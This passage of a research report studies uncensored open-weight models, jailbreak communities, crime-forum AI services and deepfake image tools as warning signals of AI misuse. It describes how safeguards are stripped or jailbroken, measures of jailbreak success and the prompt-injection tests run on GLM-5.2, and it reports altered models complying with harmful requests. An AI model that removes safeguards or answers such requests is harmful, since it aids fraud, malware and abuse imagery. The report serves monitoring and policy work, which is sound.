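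Application builders use a narrow range of these models. A single family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it in its standard catalogue. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. About 110 applications, some of which may overlap with these, connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use an uncensored model by chatting with a bot.

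Companies use the same chain, so a count of uncensored models measures some commercial activity as well as hobbyist activity. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French developer Mistral. Community accounts then made 73 repackaged copies of it, and 77 GitHub repositories use either that model or Venice.ai's service.

### Uploads and applications

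The big jump in uploads came after the roughly fivefold growth in applications began to accelerate in mid-2025, so it gave no early warning of use. In the 10a Labs data, producers published an average of 89 originals a month in the 22 months to October 2025, and then 338 a month from November. Someone waiting for that jump would have noticed the growth in applications four or five months late.

The timing better matches the maturing of Ollama's catalogue, and the applications' documentation features Ollama prominently. Both suggest that ease of installation mattered more than the supply of models. Most application builders have little use for a model on Hugging Face that nobody has compressed or added to a catalogue.

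The evidence for this is still fairly limited. 10a Labs gives no monthly count of catalogue entries to compare with the applications, and "maturing" has no specific date. Documentation shows how builders installed a model but not why they started building. AI coding tools were also making small programs easier to write in 2025, so the number of applications might have grown even if Ollama had not changed. Dividing the number of applications by the number of all new GitHub projects that use locally run models would remove much of that effect.

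Lin and colleagues found that new uncensored models rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025, shortly before applications accelerated. Most of these were compressed copies, which 10a Labs' figures for originals leave out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024. So the surge in originals in November 2025 came too late to be a warning, but total uploads, including copies, had been rising for two years before applications accelerated.

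That earlier rise wouldn't have helped a forecaster much. A series that climbs for two years precedes almost anything that happens at the end of them, and nothing in it pointed to mid-2025 in particular. A proper test would check whether applications followed each of several separate rises in uploads after a similar delay. The 10a Labs data also stop about four months after the November surge, which is too soon to rule out a slower effect on applications.

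Uploads seem to follow the release of new base models quite closely. Sokhansanj saw jumps in uncensored uploads after major releases such as Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first model that autumn, and a slowdown in 2025, when there were fewer notable releases. Base model releases also seem to affect which models people alter. 10a Labs found that the share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, largely because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used.

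### When a new tool inflates the count

The jump in November 2025 happened because somebody released a free program that automated altering models, which had previously taken specialist knowledge. 10a Labs found no models made with the program in October and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of new originals. Their share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

The tool made it easier to alter existing models but did not make those models any better at writing malware or planning an attack. The almost fourfold rise in the monthly totals is therefore not good evidence that a dangerous capability was spreading that much faster. One account used the tool to work through 72 families of base models in 79 days. Companies release important new families more slowly than that, so much of the output was probably altered versions of older models.

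The simplest correction is to leave out the new tool's output. The tool produced 132 of November's roughly 238 originals (132 ÷ 0.555), leaving 106, not far above the earlier average of 89. If the tool's share was about 54% for the whole period to early March, the remaining originals averaged around 155 a month (338 × 0.46). On this count, output rose by about three quarters, compared with almost quadrupling in the raw figures.

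This correction can remove too much or too little. Some producers switched from older methods to the new tool, and leaving out their models makes it look as if they had stopped. For 21% of all originals in the census, the makers gave no information about how they altered the model, and for another 17% they named only a general method, so the adjusted figure may still include some of the tool's output. The average of 89 also covers 22 months, and the level just before November may have been higher.

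Counting base models gets around most of these problems:

coverage = base models with an altered copy within 30 days ÷ base models released

Suppose companies release 20 base models in a month, and hobbyists publish 100 altered versions of eight of them. After a new tool appears, companies release another 20, and hobbyists publish 400 altered versions of nine of them. Uploads have quadrupled, but coverage has only risen from 40% to 45%. Extra versions of the same model don't add to coverage, and neither do altered versions of old models.

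The number of producers is worth tracking separately, because a larger group may react faster to the next release. The tool's arrival coincided with growth from roughly 640 producers to over 1,055. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning.

New tools and methods can also distort keyword counts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. People usually put the method's name in the model's name, which makes these models easy to find by keyword. If people switch to such a method from ones that don't appear in model names, a keyword count will rise even if the number of uncensored models stays the same.

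### Why three censuses disagree

The three totals look fairly close, but they count different things over different periods.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Method | Links between models and datasets | Keywords and filtering rules | Keywords, crawls and GPT-5 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Text models whose name, tags or description contain a keyword | Models altered on purpose, with copies, merges and datasets |
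| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 75% | At least 47.5% | 66% |

Lin and colleagues wanted to find uncensored models that aren't described as uncensored. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets from Hugging Face and linked each model to the models and data used to build it. They then trained a neural network on labelled examples to infer the remaining labels from these links. For example, a model is probably uncensored if its page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training set full of harmful answers. The method was right on 98.9% of the labelled examples. This figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the labels came largely from the same descriptions that the network read.

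Their definition also includes models that never had safety training. Mistral's first base model, with 20 million downloads, tops their list, and several early EleutherAI models are on it too. Such models can produce harmful text, but their presence on the list is not evidence that hobbyists are removing safeguards.

Sokhansanj used a different search, with keywords that included "uncensored" and "jailbreak" but also "roleplay", which many people use for models whose safeguards they never altered. He kept ambiguous cases to avoid missing poorly labelled models. These choices may make his total too high, but a keyword search also misses altered models whose names don't indicate the change, which may make it too low.

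10a Labs uses the narrowest definition but has the largest total, mainly because its census runs later. At 89 originals a month, it had counted only about 1,960 by the end of October 2025. About 44% of its 3,471 originals appeared in the last four and a half months, after the other two censuses had ended. Joining monthly figures from different censuses into one series would also be misleading. Lin and colleagues counted 872 in March 2025 alone, almost as many as the 879 to 1,077 that 10a Labs recorded in the peak months of early 2026. A combined graph would therefore show hardly any growth over that year, although each method on its own would probably have shown a good deal.

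All three censuses rely on Hugging Face for their models. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of their uncensored models had spread to at least one of five other platforms, with 1,670 on ModelScope, the largest Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, and 2,473 on OpenCSG. These findings count against Sokhansanj's argument that other sites matter much less and that Chinese regulation limits uncensored models on ModelScope. Lin and colleagues searched only for models they had already found on Hugging Face, so nobody knows how many exist only on Chinese sites. This is a serious gap for a warning system, since the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the first altered copy could well appear on a Chinese site.

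GitHub is also an incomplete record of applications. Its search can't show private projects and returns at most 1,000 results per query, a limit that cut off some of 10a Labs' Chinese and Japanese searches. Lin and colleagues identified 52 commercial websites running uncensored models, partly by examining the sites' network traffic. A search of public code would miss most such services.

### What download counts measure

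Hugging Face's public download counts are an imperfect guide to which of these thousands of models matter, because they don't show how many people use each one. Someone who rents a new server each morning may download the same model every day.

Automated software adds a lot of noise to download counts. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose routine tests repeatedly download a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses. Using Hugging Face's internal records, they counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and for many analyses counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Outsiders can't fully reproduce these corrections because the public data don't identify users.

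The public download figures are also awkward to use for timing. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face gives downloads only for the past month and for all time, and that figures were missing for 9.7% of the models in his census. A monitoring team has to record the numbers regularly from the start, because it can't later recover the counts for a model's first weeks.

Download totals depend heavily on a few popular models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million of those, and most of the ten are base models or ordinary company releases. Sokhansanj counted 43 million downloads across his whole census, not much more than the 38 million for one standard Qwen model.

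Download figures also misrepresent which formats people use. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and he concluded that most of them were not in active use. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* suggests otherwise. It describes a 293-day search for computers that run Ollama and accept connections from the internet. The search found 175,108 of them, and compressed four-bit formats made up 72% of the formats recorded, against 19% for 16-bit ones. Installing a model from Ollama's catalogue doesn't add to Hugging Face's download count, which may explain much of the difference. But Ollama users favour compressed models, so the search probably overstates how common those models are among all users.

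Scans like this come closer to measuring deployment than download counts do, because they find installed models. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 machines with a standard "uncensored" set of instructions, about 0.1% of the total. This is a minimum, because the instructions on most machines aren't visible and the count leaves out altered models that run without instructions. The scan also misses home computers that accept no outside connections. Repeating it every month could still show whether use was growing.

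### Measuring delay and capability

A warning system needs to know how soon after date 2 people can get an uncensored version of the new model, and how good that version is. The number of uploads answers neither question. Two delays, both counted from the day the developer publishes the weights, would be more useful:

alteration delay = date of first altered copy that passes − release date

repackaging delay = date of first ready-to-run altered copy that passes − release date

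A copy should pass the test only if it answers requests that the original refuses and still performs well on the tasks that matter. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. A hobbyist uploads an altered version on 4 March, but it fails the test. Another version passes on 9 March, and a compressed copy of that one passes on 10 March. The delay is eight days for the full version and nine for the compressed copy. A team that trusted the first upload's label would have recorded a delay of three days.

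Labels are unreliable. Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, though one unaltered model complied with 39%. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. The classifier in the 10a Labs census had no such human check. The models were not a random sample, but the result shows that an "uncensored" model may still refuse a fair number of requests.

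Researchers disagree about how much ability a model loses when its safety training is removed. Sokhansanj found that altered models gave nonsensical answers 2.6% of the time and failed to answer 0.6% of the time, and concluded that users need not give up capability to get compliance. However, his test measured willingness to answer, and a model that has lost some programming skill can still write fluent sentences. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports measurable losses in altered models and calls the results at frontier scale uncertain. Both may be right, because Sokhansanj tested models of 14 to 70 billion parameters and the strongest open-weight models are many times larger.

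Another weakness of the censuses is that many of the models they count are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion. Thousands of altered copies of small models provide very little evidence about whether anyone has successfully altered a large model like Kimi K3.

An altered model's capability can be measured in months behind closed models, just as the lag is. Suppose a new open-weight model matches closed models from four months earlier, but the best altered copy matches only those from six months earlier. For someone whose requests the original would refuse, the relevant lag at that point is six months. That lag may shrink as hobbyists publish better versions, so the team should test new copies for some weeks after the release.

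None of the three censuses reports these delays, although 10a Labs collected the publication dates needed to calculate them. The closest published measurement is in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025), which tracked how much people improved base models in the days after release. Modified versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored more than 10% higher within a few days, and hobbyists seemed to exhaust the most useful ideas in about a month. The study did not separate uncensored models from other modified models, but it suggests that the alteration delay for a small, eagerly awaited model could be only days.

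The delay is harder to predict for very large models because few hobbyists can afford the hardware to alter or test them. Some of these models may go months without an altered copy that passes testing. The team should keep these cases in the calculation as unfinished observations, as with the gaps between open and closed models, and report the share of base models that still have no working altered copy after 7, 30 and 90 days.

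## Reading jailbreak communities and crime forums

A jailbreak is evidence about a closed model's safeguards, which the developer can still repair. It doesn't indicate when an open-weight model will match that model. Any warning it gives is therefore about date 4, because it may show which forbidden uses people want and how easily they can get them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) dates the first sharing of jailbreaks to 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out.

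Much of the demand looks harmless, however. In a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13.7% said they had tried once to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to provide, and 14.0% had tried several times. Most did it out of curiosity, for fun or to get information it had withheld. If more than a quarter of users have tried, the volume of jailbreak talk is a poor measure of criminal interest.

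### How jailbreaks spread and how long they last

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, over the year to December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted these, 79% posted only one, but 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families. Most families were small and lasted 42 days on average, while the few large ones lasted 208 days and spread to about seven sources each.

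Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. From September 2023 the websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection, so an observer watching only the busiest source could have seen jailbreaks three weeks late. One of these sites, FlowGPT, asks users to name the model a prompt is for. About 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for the stronger GPT-4, so most of this activity did not target the frontier model.

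In 2023 a good jailbreak could last for months. The oldest of the five most effective ones in Shen and colleagues' study had been online for over 240 days. An update to ChatGPT that November cut the success rate of about 71% of the tested jailbreaks to below 10%. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and ran it on later ones. It missed 0.2% at first and 5.5% nine months later, which suggests that new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones. The two studies are not independent, because Piet and colleagues took some of their jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection. They drew others from a fan site in proportion to users' votes, which favours older, popular jailbreaks.

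Jailbreaks seem to have become much shorter-lived since then. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied crime forums up to July 2026 and found widespread frustration from late 2024 onwards, with users complaining that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. These are users' impressions, whereas the 240 days is a measured time online, but that difference alone can't explain a drop from months to days.

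Most of what circulates also works badly. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 suspected weaknesses, gathered from online communities between January and May 2025, on nine commercial models. Success rates were only about 1 to 3%, depending on the platform the item came from. Repeated attempts help an attacker somewhat. Ten independent tries with a 3% chance each would succeed at least once about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰), but a prompt that a model has refused once will often fail again.

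### What a working jailbreak delivers

Government testers already use jailbreaks from these communities. To test safeguards against cyber misuse, CAISI finds which of 30 public jailbreaks works best on each model, then measures how the model responds to 30 malicious requests with that jailbreak applied. This imitates an attacker who reads the forums and uses the most effective jailbreak.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak that worked best on it. CAISI also scored how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that the jailbreak tended to reduce that detail. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in answers to sensitive biology questions too. A forum post that shows a model answering a forbidden question is therefore weak evidence that the model answered as well as it could.

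A lack of jailbreaks can be misleading, because people don't need one when a model helps without it. In the same evaluation, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten of the attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, none with an openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused.

Public attacks also give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails and documents could take control of GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, but GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the American models to attacks that an automated system tailored to each model.

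Researchers disagree about how much ability a jailbroken model loses. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 fared no better than smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that the average loss across 28 jailbreaks fell from 33.1% for the weakest Claude model tested to 7.7% for the strongest. The newer result is probably the better guide to current closed models, so what happened with GLM-5.2 may not happen with them.

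A monitoring team that tests a public jailbreak should therefore record two figures and multiply them:

useful yield = share of requests answered × share of normal performance kept

Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 60% of requests but lowers the model's score on a test from 75% to 50%. The model keeps two thirds of its performance, so the jailbreak's useful yield is 60% × 2/3, or 40%. A second jailbreak that gets answers to 90% of requests but preserves only a third of the performance yields 30%, although it would look more impressive on a forum.

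### What crime forums sell

Sellers took up jailbreaks within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, from ChatGPT's release to October 2023. They found 25 listings for 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The first relied on jailbreak prompts and appeared on 12 April 2023, 133 days after ChatGPT's release and 94 days after the first post in the most widely shared family that Shen and colleagues traced. Free projects of the same kind had been appearing on a public website since late February.

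Hobbyists were thus about three months ahead of the first seller. This is a single case from when the technology was new, and the gap may well be shorter now that sellers know what to look for.

The researchers tried to obtain the services and got nine, seven of them by paying. Three more sellers took payment and delivered nothing. One was WormGPT, the best known of the services, which still received at least $28,325 in about two months. Its income is evidence of what buyers hoped for, but not of what the product could do. Four of the working services used ordinary OpenAI models.

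By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services were still running. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. Counting listings would therefore have made the market look stable.

Hughes and colleagues gathered 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added data for the first half of 2026. Sellers promoted models supposedly made for crime on most of the major forums until late 2024, though discussion of them had been shrinking since early that year. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Most users who discussed these products wanted free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them.

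Trade in ordinary accounts has lasted longer. Forum users hit the usage limits of mainstream chatbots and look for cheap premium accounts, which others resell. In 2026 the researchers saw a notable increase in scams, usually by sellers offering access to Claude that they didn't have.

| What sellers offer | What buyers often get | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| A model built for crime | An ordinary model with a jailbreak, or an altered open-weight model | Demand, and perhaps weak safeguards |
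| A cheap account on a mainstream chatbot | The same model everyone else uses | Demand for the model, often for ordinary coding |
| Special access to a leading model | Sometimes nothing | Which model buyers currently believe is best |

None of these offers is good evidence of a new capability. Some forum users don't buy the paid services at all. Lin and colleagues later studied uncensored models and found 32 listings about them on three underground forums. Experienced users there were also showing newcomers how to replace the paid services cheaply.

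### Hobby forums and crime forums as sources

Different kinds of criminals start talking about AI at very different times. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined nine fraud-related communities on the darknet forum Dread from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments, or 0.30%, mentioned AI. ChatGPT came up 375 times, while WormGPT and four similar products came up 109 times combined. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions.

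The community that discusses defrauding banks first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money-laundering community first mentioned it after 27 months. Both dates are uncertain because the two communities mentioned AI only eight times in total, so one stray comment could have moved either date by months. The order in which communities began discussing AI is more believable. People who like tools talk about them first, so waiting for bank fraudsters to discuss AI would have meant a long delay.

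By then the harm may already be large. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Victims can be wrong about whether a criminal used AI, but the complaints still far outnumber the eight forum mentions. Hughes and colleagues found little practical discussion of faked video or voices in commercial fraud, and suspect that more professional groups do this work away from the open forums, which is a likely explanation for the gap. Monitoring open crime forums may therefore miss some of the most costly uses.

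Reports from AI laboratories and security companies can fill part of this gap, since a laboratory sees what its own users do. Hughes and colleagues describe an Anthropic report on espionage groups that used coding assistants to run existing hacking tools at greater scale. The groups would have been unlikely to announce this on a forum. But outsiders usually can't check the data behind such reports, and security companies have a commercial reason to present a small experiment as a major trend.

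Hobby forums are a better source than crime forums on whether a jailbreak works. Members test one another's prompts, argue about the results and on some sites vote on them, and most have nothing to sell. Crime forums are better evidence of what people will pay for. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that produce abusive images, because sellers can charge for bypassing safeguards only while it takes skill. A falling price could mean that safeguards have weakened or that more sellers have entered the market.

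Forum evidence somewhat supports the idea that safeguards limit date 4. Hughes and colleagues concluded that even safeguards people can bypass add enough cost and delay to hinder large-scale misuse. Their 2026 data also show forum users adopting Claude for general programming, much as legitimate companies did. That use rarely requires a jailbreak, so counting jailbreaks would miss it.

### What observers miss

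People have the most reason to hide the most valuable jailbreaks. In Shen and colleagues' data, one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and members had asked one another not to post it publicly. Discord was the first source for 42.9% of the items that Gasmi and colleagues collected in 2025, and they monitored only public servers. Crime forums may be becoming less important as users move to Discord, Telegram and YouTube.

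Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals were making large gains with AI, a visible trade in tools and services would normally have developed. This is a fair argument about methods that earn more when many people buy them, but it is weaker when a group profits by keeping a method to itself.

Several developers pay outsiders to report jailbreaks privately, and Zhu and colleagues included submissions to Anthropic's bounty programme among their 28 test cases. Bounties are good for safety because they give developers a chance to fix weaknesses before they spread, but they also keep some jailbreaks off the forums. Skilled people have the most to gain from a bounty, so amateurs may be producing a growing share of the jailbreaks that remain public. If so, tests based on public jailbreaks will make safeguards look stronger than they are.

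A quiet forum can therefore mean that safeguards have improved, that sharing has gone private or that the model rarely refuses. A monitoring team can partly separate these explanations by testing every new model on the same requests, with and without a fixed set of old public jailbreaks. If the model answers the requests without a jailbreak, people have little need for one, so a quiet forum isn't evidence of safety. If it refuses them but the old jailbreaks still work, better safeguards can't explain the silence. If it refuses everything, safeguards have probably improved against known attacks, but private jailbreaks may still work.

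Automated monitoring can also exaggerate how common its target is. Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but on their own they gave a misleading picture of the forums because they left out uses of AI that were far more common in random samples. The model was also almost always wrong when classifying the kind of use a thread described, including whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. A warning system needs that judgement, so people still have to read a random sample of threads as well as the ones the software selects.

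## Checking hobbyist activity against later harm: image generation

Image generation has the longest record linking hobbyist activity to documented harm. Hobbyists were sharing AI-made pornography of real people by late 2017, and researchers, charities and governments have since dated many of the consequences. The lead times below end at the first documentation of harm at scale, so they are upper limits: the harm may have been widespread for months before anyone counted it.

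### Face-swapped videos

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image or video of a real person. The name comes from a Reddit user who put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) dates the forum r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017. VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) suggests the forum opened weeks later, after VICE reporters had found the user in December. Either way, outsiders could have known about the videos by 12 December, when The Next Web's *AI creates fake celebrity porn* (2017) described them.

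By mid-January 2018, forum members had built an easy-to-use program for making such videos, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. Reddit closed the forum, which then had nearly 90,000 subscribers, on 7 February, 57 days after the Next Web article. Discord, Twitter and other services had banned the videos during the previous week.

Deeptrace, a company that sells deepfake detection, counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 the following summer, 96% of them pornographic (Ajder et al.). On 18 March 2019, Virginia passed a law that extended its ban on maliciously sharing intimate images to falsely created ones. The Next Web (2019) called Virginia one of the first US states to do so.

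The lead time was about a year if the December 2018 count is the first evidence of harm at scale. But a forum with 90,000 subscribers is also evidence of scale, and the lead time was only eight weeks if measured to its closure. The posts that made up the signal also harmed the first victims, so they gave those victims no warning.

The counts are rough. Deeptrace searched only English-language sources, and IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that Ajder acknowledged limits in the data. Still, the upward trend is clear enough. New Zealand's Classification Office cites a later count of roughly 85,000 videos at the end of 2020, which implies that the number had doubled about every seven months since mid-2019, though better searching may account for some of the increase.

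### Stable Diffusion and child abuse imagery

On 13 April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a closed model that makes images from written descriptions. The startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable open-weight model, 131 days later, on 22 August. People with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home straight away (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so dates 2 and 3 fell on the same day.

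Misuse began even earlier because someone had leaked the model. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates this misuse to 17 August. Reddit banned several forums for AI-made pornography within days of the official release. That autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew warned in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that people could now produce intimate images of specific individuals almost effortlessly, and that new interfaces would make it easier still. An observer could therefore have recognised the signal by late August 2022, and at least some people did within a few months.

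Their warning centred on pornography of adults and on harassment, but the best early counts of harm concern children. These come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Its analysts first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023. Over five weeks that May and June, they investigated 29 reports and confirmed such imagery at seven web addresses. These findings led to the charity's first public alarm, *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF ‘sounds alarm’* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2023), on 18 July.

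The first large count followed in October. The Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 were. Measured from late August 2022, the lead time is a little over a year to this count, or seven to nine months to the analysts' first sighting.

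Governments responded to the documented harm rather than the earlier signal. *UK and US pledge to combat rise in AI-generated images* (Jacques, 2023) reported a joint pledge on 27 September 2023, ten weeks after the charity's alarm and 13 months after the signal. UK laws from 1978 and 2009 already made the images illegal but did not clearly cover the models that people adapted to make them. The British government announced an offence covering those models in February 2025, and the bill was still before Parliament in March 2026.

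Later figures are harder to read, because the growth depends heavily on what one counts.

| Internet Watch Foundation measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI-made images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

The first row comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 14% rise comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and the 2024 total in that row is derived from that rise. If the totals include the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. All these figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, which may be a small and changing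 share of what exists.

The jump in videos followed a July 2024 warning from the Internet Watch Foundation of a rapid escalation in the scale and sophistication of AI-made imagery, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). The charity's analysts then dealt with 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, according to its *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website*. But the charity was watching abuse material already in circulation, so its successful forecast is not evidence that hobbyist uploads would have given the same warning.

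### Add-ons on Civitai

The best record of hobbyist activity is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The label was used almost entirely for models that depict real people. The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads, and 80% were adapters. The subjects included private individuals as well as celebrities, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

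Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model that people could adapt cheaply. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand. In their sample, 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants depicted identifiable people, and 96% of the people depicted were women. As with uncensored text models, the release of a new base model set off the surge in uploads.

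Civitai hosted 1,884 of the deepfake variants in this sample and Hugging Face hosted 197, so someone watching only Hugging Face would have seen less than a tenth of them. Uploading was also concentrated, as one account uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

These figures can't show when harm began, because they measure the hobbyist activity that is supposed to warn of it. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, and a download count doesn't show how many images someone made or whether they were sexual. Tags are little help, since Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide their intentions. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "nude".

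The Civitai uploads also have only an indirect link to the child abuse figures, through the shared use of adapters. The Oxford researchers found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic minors. *Harm without limits* describes how adapters moved production of abuse material from specialists to ordinary users, and reports that analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Bengio and colleagues also identify modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material.

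### Nudification apps and the EU ban

Nudification apps use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. An early one, DeepNude, went online on 23 June 2019. Four days later, a critical news article brought so many visitors that the site failed within 24 hours. Its makers claimed 95,464 active users for June. They then withdrew the app, saying the world was not ready for it, but other people kept distributing copies.

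For DeepNude, the lead time was a few days at most. It was a finished product, so its users didn't have to wait for hobbyists to adapt a model or write instructions. The face-swapping forum had appeared 18 months earlier and might have suggested that something like DeepNude was coming, but nothing on the forum indicated when.

Virginia's law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, could cover people who maliciously shared an app's output, but it did not ban the apps. The European Union's ban on the apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than seven years after DeepNude. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage over sexual images made with Grok, Elon Musk's commercial chatbot. Legislators reached agreement on 7 May 2026, within months of that scandal, so public harm from a large company seems to have prompted them to act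 much faster than years of hobbyist activity had.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which prohibits AI systems intended to make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce "without requiring significant technical modification". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

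These terms apply more easily to a company with a product than to a hobbyist. A general image model that produces such images only after someone trains an adapter may fall outside the ban, and a fine based on turnover means little to an anonymous uploader. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

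### The lead times compared

| Stage | Signal recognisable | Harm documented at scale | Early government response | Lead time on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped pornography | 12 December 2017 (firm) | December 2018 (firm for the count, but harm was widespread earlier) | Virginia law, 18 March 2019 (firm) | 8 weeks to 12 months |
| Nudification apps | 27 June 2019 (firm) | End of June 2019 (weak, from the makers' own user figures) | EU ban on the apps, 2 December 2026 (firm) | Days |
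| AI-made child abuse images | Late August 2022 (firm to within days) | September 2023 (firm for the count, but analysts saw examples that spring) | UK–US pledge, reported 27 September 2023 (firm to within days) | 7 to 13 months |
| AI-made child abuse videos | July 2024 (month only, and not from hobbyists) | First half of 2025 (fairly firm) | UK offence announced, February 2025 (month only) | 6 to 12 months |

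Only the first and third rows describe hobbyist activity that an outsider could have used as a warning, and two cases are too few to average. In both, platforms reacted within days or weeks of the signal, but governments took more than a year. The UK's February 2025 announcement came before anyone had published figures on the jump in videos, but by then the government had known about AI-made still images for a year and a half.

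### Why the signal worked

Hobbyists could start early because the models were small. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation described the software as a couple of gigabytes that people could run offline. That is a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3. Hobbyists didn't have to wait for a smaller model, so a large community formed within days of the release, and much of its activity was public.

Image-generation uploads were also unusually specific. An adapter made to depict a particular actress usually has her name in its title, so an observer can tell what it is for without running it, whereas a text model labelled "uncensored" might be for horror fiction or for fraud.

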